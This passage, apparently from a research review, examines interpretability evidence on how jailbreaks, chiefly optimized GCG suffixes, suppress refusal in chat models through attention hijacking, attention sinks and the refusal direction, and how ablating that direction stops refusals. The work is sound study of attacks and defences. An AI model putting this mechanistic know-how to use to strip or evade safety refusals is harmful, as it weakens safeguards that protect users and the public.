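Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model refuses only if head A signals harm *and* head B signals that the user wants instructions, and a jailbreak suppresses both signals. Noising either head stops the refusal, so both are necessary. Denoising only one head doesn't restore refusal, because the other is still suppressed. If a signal from A *or* B is enough for refusal, denoising either head restores it, and noising only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use circuits of this kind to argue that patching in only one direction can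 miss most of the components involved.

Showing that a component is sufficient also gives little evidence about where a signal originates. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words into a prediction. Denoising the neuron alone restores the right answer, even though the circuit needs the head, because the neuron's saved value already includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer would always restore the first word of a refusal, but would not show how the model produced it.

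### Choosing the prompts to compare

Patching can only locate components that process what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer must be a country.

What patching reveals about a jailbreak depends on which two prompts are compared. Patching between a harmful request and a harmless one of the same form traces how the model represents harm, while patching between a plain request and its jailbroken version traces everything the added text changed, including length, style and topic. The best pair for finding out why one attempt succeeded is probably a successful jailbreak and a failed one with nearly the same wording.

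The second pair is difficult to use because patching position by position requires prompts with the same number of tokens, and jailbreaks add tokens. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged text, ran patching experiments only on kinds of damage that preserve length. Jailbreak researchers can either patch only the positions that both prompts share, such as the chat-template tokens, or pad the plain request with harmless text to match the jailbreak's length. Padding also controls for dilution.

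### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, the new value can affect every later component. Path patching restricts the change to one chosen component, which receives the head's output from the other run while every other component receives the original output.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that give the same result under ordinary patching. In one, a head signals harm and a later feed-forward block turns that signal into refusal. In the other, the head promotes refusal directly and the block only amplifies or dampens the effect. Patching the direct path from the head to the output changes refusal only in the second arrangement. The distinction matters for claims about attention because a head may only deliver information that other components act on.

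### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis quantifies these comparisons. In its standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models, treating a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

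Write $y(a, z_b)$ for the model's output on prompt $a$ when the mediator $z$ has the value it would take on prompt $b$. If $p$ is the plain request and $k$ the jailbreak prompt, the effects are

$$\text{total} = y(k, z_k) - y(p, z_p)$$
$$\text{direct} = y(k, z_p) - y(p, z_p)$$
$$\text{indirect} = y(p, z_k) - y(p, z_p)$$

The direct effect is the jailbreak's effect when the mediator is held at its plain value, and the indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator. Vig and colleagues divide each effect by the baseline $y(p, z_p)$ because their baselines varied widely. This doesn't change the effects' relative sizes for a single prompt.

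Their outcome measure was gender bias, calculated as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, which is the increase in the ratio divided by its original value, was therefore about 93.

An invented example shows how the calculation works for a jailbreak. Suppose that four runs give these probabilities of refusal:

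| | Mediator from plain run | Mediator from jailbreak run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The total effect is 0.10 − 0.95 = −0.85. The indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55, or 65% of the total, and the direct effect is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25, or 29%. The indirect and direct effects add up to −0.80. The remaining −0.05 is an interaction, meaning that the two changes together reduce refusal slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

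Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of patching differ by exactly this term. Putting the jailbreak's mediator into the plain run lowers refusal by 0.55. Putting the plain mediator into the jailbreak run raises refusal by 0.60, which is 71% of the total effect. Both figures are correct, but researchers who report only one should state which.

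The gap can be much larger than in this example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures. The rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) for prompts that differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 for prompts that differed more. They prove that the interaction is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the mediator and the rest of the model, and by how nonlinear the later layers are. A long role-play frame moves both far, so interactions could be substantial in jailbreak studies.

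Different mediators' shares of the total effect can add up to more than 100%. For example, if a head sends a signal to a feed-forward block and the block produces the refusal, the same effect passes through both, and each could have an indirect effect equal to 65% of the total effect.

Vig and colleagues also used attention weights as mediators. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they replaced the weights with those the model computes when the last word is "he", but left the words unchanged. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing the weights in just ten heads matched the effect of changing them in all 144. In four of the five GPT-2 models, changing the weights in every head had a larger effect than changing the word while keeping the weights fixed.

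This is close to the experiment needed to test the attention account of jailbreaks. Patching a head's whole output would change both which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them, whereas patching only the weights changes just which tokens it attends to. But Vig and colleagues had an easier task because their prompts differed by one word, so the two sets of weights had the same length. A head's weights over a 30-token prompt can't simply replace its weights over a 90-token one.

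### Activations the model never produces

A model's response to an internal state it could never produce may reveal nothing about how it normally works. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that zeros and dataset averages, which ablation can substitute for a model's activations, are both too far from the activations the model can actually produce.

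Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how far. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If $m$ is the midpoint between a component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner prompt minus its value on the original, then replacing the component's value with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

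The original value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1, and the midpoint between them 0. For the head that pushes towards refusal by 5.5 on a harmful request and 4.5 on a harmless one, zero ablation has a dose of −10, so it moves the head ten times as far past the midpoint as swapping in the harmless request's value would.

Corrupting the input carries a similar risk. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of key words, and swapping those words for similar ones. They tested both on a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On intact prompts, the circuit's "name mover" heads, which copy the right name, gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping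 the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise left attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

The damage also affected the patching results. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers brought performance back completely after a word swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping words wherever possible.

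Patching between two natural prompts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each activation occurs in some real run, but the combination of a jailbreak's mediator with a plain request's other activations may never occur. Trying intermediate values helps, because an effect that grows steadily as the mediator moves from one value to the other is easier to believe than one that appears only at the extreme.

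### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. After they disabled the attention heads in one layer, the heads in a later layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally reduced the score of the model's top answer, reduced it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

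At that rate, removing an attention layer that adds 2.0 to the score of a refusal would lower the score by only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues therefore advise measuring both a component's direct contribution to the output and the full effect of removing it. They call the effect of removal the "total effect", but Vig and colleagues use that term for the effect of changing the prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" is a misleading name because removing a component doesn't activate a backup. Suppose one neuron adds 3.0 to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 1.0, for a net gain of 2.0. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2.0 instead of 3.0, which can look as if the later neuron compensated for the loss.

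They tested this on four chat models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that accounted for most of the verdict and measured the response of 81 later units. If a unit switches on only in an emergency, its response should stay flat at low doses and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. These results may not extend to refusal, because they cover one task with a one-word answer and the units were chosen for their clear connection to words for truth or falsity.

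On either explanation, removing heads one at a time underestimates the importance of some of them. Removing them in groups helps, but can still mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 damaged its performance on the name task less than ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Evidently, some of the other heads reduce performance further once the circuit is gone.

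### Results that depend on the metric

Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of corruption and metric can change which components look important. In GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject of a factual statement with noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward blocks around layer 16. Swapping the subject for another one produced a peak between a fifth and a half as high. When they measured the effect as a change in probability, the last token of the subject mattered 4.3 times as much as its middle tokens. The ratio was 1.2 when they used the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

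They recommend the difference in scores, partly because probability can't fall below zero. If a corrupted prompt has already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, a head that works against that answer can lower it by at most 0.03, and will probably go unnoticed. Similarly, if the probability of refusal under a jailbreak is 0.10, a head that works against refusal can lower it by at most 0.10, and would probably go unnoticed too.

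Converting the invented example to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, shows how much can depend on this choice:

| Effect | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.85 | −5.14 |
| Indirect | −0.55 (65%) | −3.35 (65%) |
| Direct | −0.25 (29%) | −2.10 (41%) |
| Interaction | −0.05 | +0.31 |

For the same runs, changing the scale raises the direct share from 29% to 41% and reverses the sign of the interaction. Whether two changes "reinforce each other" therefore depends on the scale used.

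Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference in scores can mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model will lower the score of its most likely output and so make the alternative look better. A patch that breaks a jailbroken model could therefore seem to restore refusal when the model is actually producing nonsense. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and checking the individual scores. For jailbreaks, it also makes sense to generate full replies and count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately.

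### Patching a direction instead of a component

Models often represent a feature as a direction in a vector that also carries much else, so researchers sometimes patch only that direction. If $v$ is a unit vector and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of two runs' activations on it, patching run $B$ from run $A$ gives

$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a subspace can change the output through a route that the model wasn't using. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, with the value (1, 0) in run $A$ and (−1, 0) in run $B$. The first coordinate differs between the runs, but no later component reads it. The second could change the output, but is 0 in both runs.

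Suppose we now patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to run $B$ and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the patch had transferred the feature. But the output of neither run depended on the difference between them at this point.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the GPT-2 name task. They searched for a direction with the right causal effect and found one in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching the whole activation is a simple check. In the example, this gives run $B$ the activation (1, 0), so the second coordinate stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues also recommend confirming a direction's role with other experiments, and argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.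 This is somewhat reassuring for work on the refusal direction, which is in the residual stream.

Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest the finding. One disagreement is about how to describe the dormant route. Makelov and colleagues discuss an alternative reading, in which the component contains two subspaces that both really carry the feature but normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs the balance. They think this is unlikely to be the usual explanation, because a misleading direction probably exists in every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange the feature. Under either reading, a jailbreak study that uses such a patch shows that the direction *can* control refusal, but needs more evidence to show that the jailbreak uses it.

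### More than one circuit may fit

Researchers usually combine the components they find into a circuit, a subset of the model supposed to account for the behaviour. To test it, they ablate or patch everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a wide range of prompts for this test, since a narrow set may not exercise the whole circuit.

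More than one circuit can pass the test. If a signal from either head A or head B is enough for refusal, circuits containing only A, only B, or both will all pass. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that researchers typically show only that a collection of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest. To claim that a jailbreak succeeds *because* it disables a particular circuit, researchers therefore have to rule out the alternatives.

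Adding up the effects of individual components isn't enough to establish the effect of patching them as a group, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the group effect also includes interactions among the components. They suggest measuring these interactions and treating large ones as a sign that a ranking of single heads may be incomplete.

Tests of circuit-finding methods on models with known circuits may also be too easy. One set of benchmarks uses small transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of 129 such programs. A method could do well on those programs and still misidentify the components behind refusal in a chat model, where interactions are probably common.

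## Experiments that change attention during a jailbreak

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, reports several experiments that change what the attention heads copy from a GCG suffix and check whether the model refuses again. The researchers had noticed that some suffixes work on many harmful requests that the GCG search never used, while others work on few. They call suffixes that work on more of these requests more "universal".

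### Blocking the routes out of a suffix

A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the vectors at the request's tokens. It can affect the reply only through the template tokens, which can attend to it before the reply begins, and through the reply's own tokens, which can attend to it as the model generates them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout on about 1,000 successful attacks, blocking each route out of the suffix in turn. Blocking the route to the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply, almost always restored refusal, and blocking any other route had less effect. They call the mechanism shallow because it depends on what reaches those tokens.

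On its own, the return of refusal is weak evidence that attention weights explain jailbreaks, because almost any theory of suffix attacks predicts it, even one in which the weights explain nothing. The vectors at the template tokens depend on the request, the suffix and one another. If those tokens can't attend to the suffix at all, their vectors are almost the same as if the attacker had sent the plain request. The only difference is that the tokens are further from the request, with a gap where the suffix is. The model refuses the plain request, so it should begin with a refusal here too.

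With the template route blocked, the model almost always refused, even though the tokens of the reply could still read the suffix. So the suffix has to take effect before the first word of the reply. If it worked mainly by steering the model back towards compliance as the reply went on, blocking the template tokens would have had much less effect.

This locates the influence at a few positions, which improves on a heat-map of the whole prompt. It doesn't show that the *amount* of attention is the cause, because a knockout changes two things at once. For example, suppose a head at the last template token gives 0.2 of its attention to the request, 0.6 to the suffix and 0.2 to the template tokens. The projection of the transformed value onto the refusal-promoting direction is +2.0 for the request, −1.0 for the suffix and 0 for the template tokens.

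| | From the request | From the suffix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as sent | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40 | 0.6 × (−1.0) = −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Suffix blocked | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Suffix's contribution cut to a tenth | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.34 |

The knockout raises the total by 1.20. Half of the increase comes from removing what the head copied from the suffix, and half comes from the request, whose weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Hu and colleagues' account of attention slipping concerns the increase from the request. If the suffix instead works by adding content that opposes refusal, the increase from removing that content matters, but the knockout produces the same refusal in either case.

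A cleaner test of whether the amount of attention matters would lower the weights on the suffix to the level that a harmless suffix of the same length receives. If the model refused again, the excess attention would look like a cause of the jailbreak. If the attack still worked, the excess would look incidental, and the explanation would have to lie in what the suffix's vectors contain.

### Copying a successful attack into a failed one

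Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. In 300 matched pairs of runs, they patched activations from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

Patching guards against a weakness of the knockout, which can restore refusal just because the attacker's text is no longer available to the model. If a patch turns a failed attack into a working one, the copied activations probably carried something that the failed attack lacked. In the pairs where the patch made no difference, either the copied activations did not contain what was missing or the rest of the failed run counteracted it.

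Patched activations still combine the heads' attention weights from the successful run with the value vectors those weights were applied to. Swapping only the weights, as Vig and colleagues did in GPT-2, would separate the two, and is feasible here if both suffixes have the same number of tokens. If the failed suffix worked with the successful suffix's weights, that would be strong evidence that the distribution of attention itself affects whether a jailbreak succeeds.

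### The dominance score

The dominance score, $D_S = c_S \cdot o / \lVert o \rVert^2$, can be above 1 or below 0. Here $c_S$ is the contribution of a set of tokens $S$ to the heads' combined output $o$. The score is above 1 when the component of $c_S$ along $o$ is longer than $o$ itself and the other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. The score is below 0 when that component points in the opposite direction to $o$.

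The two-token head from the discussion of weight and contribution is a good illustration. Token A had 0.8 of the attention and contributed +0.08, token B had 0.2 and contributed −0.40, and the total was −0.32. If that one number were the head's whole output, the scores would be

$$D_A = \frac{0.08 \times (-0.32)}{(-0.32)^2} = -0.25, \qquad D_B = \frac{-0.40 \times (-0.32)}{(-0.32)^2} = 1.25$$

The token with four times as much attention gets a negative score. So when Ben-Tov and colleagues report that GCG suffixes "hijack" attention, they are describing the heads' output, and their results can't be cited as evidence about attention weights alone.

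The suffix's dominance had a correlation with universality of 0.55 on Gemma2-2B (interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.62 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. These correlations are substantial, but dominance accounts for only 30% and 38% of the variation in how widely a suffix works.

Universal suffixes are more dominant even in failed attacks, where differences in success can't explain the result. Dominance therefore seems to be partly a property of the suffix itself. Success may also contribute to the correlation, because universal suffixes succeed more often and a model that is about to comply may process the prompt differently from one that is about to refuse. The correlation also can't rule out a common cause. Whatever makes a suffix effective on many requests might also make it prominent in the heads' output, without that prominence helping the attack succeed.

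A suffix can also dominate the output without changing the refusal signal. For example, if the output has two coordinates and only the second affects refusal, a request that contributes (0, 1) and a suffix that contributes (10, 0) give an output of (10, 1). The suffix's dominance is 100/101, or 0.99, and the request's is 0.01, but the request's push towards refusal is intact. Dominance alone could still matter if normalization in later layers weakened that push relative to everything else. A suffix that contributed (10, −1) would have about the same dominance but would cancel the refusal signal completely. Some highly dominant suffixes may fail partly because they leave the refusal signal in place.

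### Shrinking the contributions with the largest weights

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their findings to build a defence that finds the 1% of contributions with the highest attention weights and shrinks them. On a test sample in which 60% of attacks originally succeeded, the defence cut the success rate to 9%, 16% and 24% on three models, with small losses in usefulness. The 60% starting rate comes from the mix of attacks in the sample and doesn't estimate how often GCG works in general, so the relative reductions (85%, 73% and 60%) are more informative.

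This result is the paper's best evidence that attention weights carry usable information. The defence ranks contributions by weight without needing to know which tokens belong to the attacker, and the ranking evidently picks out enough of what makes the attack work. This is compatible with the earlier evidence against heat-maps because the knockouts had already shown which positions matter. A large weight can be a good guide at a position where the attack takes effect, even if a weight from an arbitrary position may mean little. Gautam and colleagues intervened much less selectively, by removing whole heads.

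The defence uses attention weights to select contributions, but it scales the product of weight and transformed value, $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$. Multiplying this product by a tenth has the same immediate effect as multiplying either the weight or the value vector by a tenth. So the defence can't show which of the two factors made those contributions harmful.

This result helps distinguish whether a suffix works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding content of its own. Shrinking a token's contribution, unlike blocking the token, doesn't shift its attention to the rest of the prompt. In the last row of the earlier table, the request's contribution stays at 0.40, and the whole improvement comes from weakening the suffix. If a suffix worked only by drawing attention away from the request, the attack should still work after shrinking what the heads copy from the suffix, because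 the request would get no more attention than before. The attack mostly stopped working, which suggests that what the suffix adds also matters.

That argument is incomplete because weakening the suffix in an early layer changes the vector at the template token, and therefore the queries in later layers. Attention in those layers may then shift back to the request without direct intervention. Recording the later layers' attention weights with the defence on would show whether this happens.

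The paper also doesn't test the effect of shrinking a random 1% of the contributions. Even that would be a weak control, because it would remove much less attention. In a head that reads 100 tokens and gives one of them half of its attention, the top 1% of weights carries 0.50 of the total and a random 1% carries 0.01 on average. A fairer control would match the amount of attention removed, as Kwon's did for prefill attacks, by shrinking other contributions with the same total weight. Without it, some of the fall in attack success could come from losing a lot of attention output, regardless of which tokens it came from. The small loss of performance in ordinary use makes this less likely, though a jailbreak prompt may be easier to disrupt than an ordinary one.

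We can learn little about attention weights from a fall in attack success without looking at how the researchers produced it, as a different defence shows. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that adds a vector along the refusal direction at the model's attention sites when a detector flags a prompt. On Mistral-7B, with a GCG suffix fitted separately to each of 100 harmful requests, attack success fell from 41% to 18%. The confidence intervals (32% to 51% and 12% to 27%) don't overlap. The replies that replaced the harmful ones were genuine refusals, and the refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 11%.

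That intervention pushes the output towards refusal directly and doesn't depend on returning the heads' attention to the request. Its relative effect was about as large as the weakest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' three results. An attack can therefore fail after an intervention on attention even if the attention weights had no special role in the attack's success.

### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

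High attention to a suffix token may only mean that the token has become an attention sink. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, an ICML paper, reports that adversarial suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and that weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%. If that is a relative reduction, the largest effect would lower a 50% success rate to 8%.

This is puzzling at first for two reasons. Attention heads copy almost nothing from an ordinary sink, so weakening the sink should have little effect. Ordinary sinks also have low dominance scores, while GCG suffixes have very high ones.

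*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers an answer to the first puzzle by tracing the effect to the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified in 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The suffix's sinks add small changes along that direction, which add up over successive layers and reduce how strongly the residual stream points towards refusal.

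Small contributions from many attention heads could together outweigh a request's push toward refusal. Suppose a suffix token receives 0.8 of a head's attention, and its transformed value has a projection of −0.1 onto the refusal direction. The head then contributes −0.08, which looks negligible. But if one head in each of 30 layers does the same, the total is −2.4, more than enough to cancel a push of +2.0 from the request. The contributions add up because they all have the same sign, whereas contributions with random signs would mostly cancel out.

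The second puzzle has several possible solutions. The suffix tokens that receive the most attention may not be the ones that contribute most to the heads' output. Or they may attract as much attention as an ordinary sink but have longer value vectors, so they still contribute substantially to the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence makes the second possibility more plausible. A suffix token that has become a sink would have some of the largest weights in the prompt, so its contributions should often fall within the top 1% that the defence shrinks. If those contributions were all close to zero, shrinking them would have had no effect.

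Sinks could also help an attack without contributing anything along the refusal direction, by taking attention that the request would otherwise have received. Weakening a sink tests this only if its score is lowered before the softmax, which returns attention to the other tokens, including the request. Scaling down the sink's contribution after the softmax leaves the attention on other tokens unchanged. These two interventions correspond to the last two rows of the earlier table, and comparing them on the same suffixes would separate the effect of lost attention from that of added content more directly than knockout or patching would.

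Another reason to use controls is that disturbing a sink can have wide effects. Barbero and colleagues found that removing the start token from a prompt made the rest of the model more sensitive to small changes. An attack that depends on a precisely optimized string might fail after any such disturbance. To test how much of the effect is specific to the attacker's tokens, researchers could weaken the start token's sink by the same amount, or weaken the sinks in a harmless suffix placed after the same request. The link to the refusal direction is some evidence that the effect is specific, because general damage would not explain why the sinks' contributions line up with that direction.

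### Which jailbreaks these results cover

All of these interventions concern optimized suffixes, and the models are small. Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated their correlations on models with about 2 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that its findings hold for several models and several methods of producing suffixes, but these are all the same kind of attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured only moderate dominance in handwritten jailbreaks, so there is little reason to expect that a defence aimed at dominant suffixes would stop a role-play jailbreak, or that the same explanation applies to it.

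The evidence is also limited to successful attacks, because a knockout can restore refusal only where the model had complied. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports its gradient-based attack on Mistral-7B because the same settings succeeded on only 6.7% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and on none to Llama-3.1-8B. Evidence about suffixes therefore comes mostly from models that are easy to jailbreak with them, and a model with stronger safety training might fail in a different way.

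Even for optimized tokens, the results depend on where the tokens are placed. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared successful GCG attacks with the tokens placed after the request and before it. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights from the reply's opening words to the optimized tokens and to the request. When the tokens came after the request in Llama-2-7B, the later layers gave more attention to the tokens than to the request, as earlier work had reported. When the tokens came first, the request received most of the attention in most layers, even though the jailbreak succeeded. The other models showed the same trend.

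The order of the text is a likely reason. Tokens placed before the request have an extra route to the reply, because the request's tokens can attend to them. The request's vectors may therefore already carry the attacker's influence when later positions attend to them, and a heat-map would appear to show the model concentrating on the harmful words. Eddoubi and colleagues found that early layers did give the optimized tokens more attention, which fits this explanation. But they measured attention only from the reply's opening words, not from the template tokens, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found the critical route for suffixes. A proper test would repeat the route knockouts with the optimized tokens before the request and include the path through the request as one of the routes.

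For attacks like these, attention to the request does not fall in most layers and does not predict refusal. Eddoubi and colleagues suggest measuring the model's internal state, such as its refusal direction, in addition to attention.

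## Evidence from the refusal direction

Hu and colleagues expect a model to comply when too little information about the request reaches its safety mechanisms, but attention weights can't show whether those mechanisms have weakened. One way to check is to use the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that separates a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Moving an activation along this direction changes whether the model refuses. If a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request, the activations just before the reply should point less strongly along the refusal direction, and that reduction should be why the model complies.

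### A difference of means

Arditi and colleagues compute the direction from a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $S$. If $x(p)$ is the residual stream at a fixed layer and position when the model reads prompt $p$, the direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next and leaves what consistently distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. These differences may include topic and phrasing as well as harm. The researchers compared candidate directions from different points in each model and kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. They named the direction for its effect and made no claim about what it represents, which could be "harm", "danger" or something with no simple description.

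Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the direction. With $\hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

For example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$, the projection is 11 and the result is (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. Components perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ don't change. Adding the direction, $x' = x + r$, shifts every activation by the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

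Arditi and colleagues tested both operations on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, ablating the direction ended most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They scored the replies to harmful requests with both a safety classifier and a search for refusal phrases, so the result doesn't just reflect a change in stock wording.

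An intervention that damaged the model in general could also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues checked the models' other abilities. Scores barely changed on three standard tests of knowledge, scientific reasoning and arithmetic, but they changed more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers suggest that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

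Later work found larger drops in TruthfulQA scores in newer models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) reported that ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8 on Gemma 2 2B and from 61.1 to 52.8 on Gemma 2 9B. They then used gradient descent to search for a direction that controls refusal while changing replies to harmless requests as little as possible. Ablating that direction lowered the scores less, to 51.4 and 56.7. Some of the original drop evidently came from what the difference of means captures besides refusal.

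### One suffix in one model

Arditi and colleagues also studied how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. They used the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B, with a single suffix and 128 harmful requests. At the last input token, the requests were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, both on their own and when followed by random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the alignment fell to roughly the level of harmless requests.

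The researchers then identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction at that token. These heads wrote much less along it when the adversarial suffix was present. They attended mainly to the request when the suffix was random, but much of that attention shifted to the suffix when it was adversarial.

Hu and colleagues' account predicts this result. The evidence is stronger than an average over all heads would be, because the heads were chosen for their relevance to refusal and the random suffixes control for dilution.

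The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the vectors at the request's tokens, and their transformed values are the same with either suffix. If the request contributes less along the refusal direction through one of these heads, the difference comes entirely from the change in attention weights.

That argument covers only the request's direct contribution through each head. The suffix and template tokens also contribute, and their vectors do change. Feed-forward blocks can also write along the direction, and Weng and colleagues found that these blocks matter more for refusal than attention heads. So the loss of alignment at the last token may be larger or smaller than the shift in attention alone would produce.

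This part of the study is also largely observational. The researchers recorded alignment, head outputs and attention weights, but did not restore the original attention weights to see whether the model refused again. They could have tested this by swapping in only the eight heads' attention weights from a run with a random suffix of the same length, much as Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights in GPT-2. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers one model and one adversarial example and does not fully explain how suffixes work.

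### Why ablation doesn't explain a jailbreak

Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, so the ablation experiments establish that refusal depends on the direction. But a model may also stop refusing for another reason, so the experiments leave open whether a particular jailbreak works by weakening the direction.

Suppose that the projection on the direction averages 6 for harmful requests that the model refuses, 1 for harmless requests, and 2 for the same harmful requests with a jailbreak. Three results together would make a good case that the jailbreak works through the direction:

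1. The jailbreak lowers the projection, and lowers it further in attempts that succeed than in similar ones that fail.
2. Raising the projection from 2 back to 6, with the jailbreak text still in place, restores refusal.
3. Moving the activations by the same distance in random directions does not.

The suffix analysis provides part of the first result, but only for one adversarial suffix. It compares that suffix with random ones, which is a weaker comparison than successful attacks with failed ones.

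In the second test, it matters how much of the refusal direction is added. Adding enough makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a large addition would restore refusal whatever the jailbreak had done. It is more informative to add back only the 4 units that the jailbreak removed. If refusal returns only after adding 8 units, the jailbreak must have done something else too, such as making later layers less responsive to the direction.

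The reverse experiment lowers the projection on a plain request from 6 to 2 to test whether the jailbreak's effect on the direction is enough to stop refusal without the jailbreak text. Ordinary ablation would lower the projection to 0 at every layer and position, whereas a jailbreak may affect only a few positions near the end of the prompt.

The reduction along the refusal direction needed to break a refusal may depend on the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that ablated a refusal direction at increasing strengths. Refusals of requests made through tools broke down under weaker ablation than refusals in conversation, in every model where both broke down. The same reduction could therefore be large enough to explain compliance with a request made through a tool but too small to explain it in conversation.

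### Zero is an arbitrary reference point

Directional ablation treats a projection of zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that there is no reason to expect zero to have this meaning. Activations are often far from zero, and their typical projection onto the refusal direction may be too. If the average projection were 26 for harmful requests and 21 for harmless ones, ablation would move an average harmful request by 26, more than five times the difference of 5 between the groups.

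Their alternative moves activations to a value that the model actually produces. Let $\nu$ be the average activation when the model complies and $r$ the average when it refuses minus $\nu$. Then

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot \nu) + \alpha r$$

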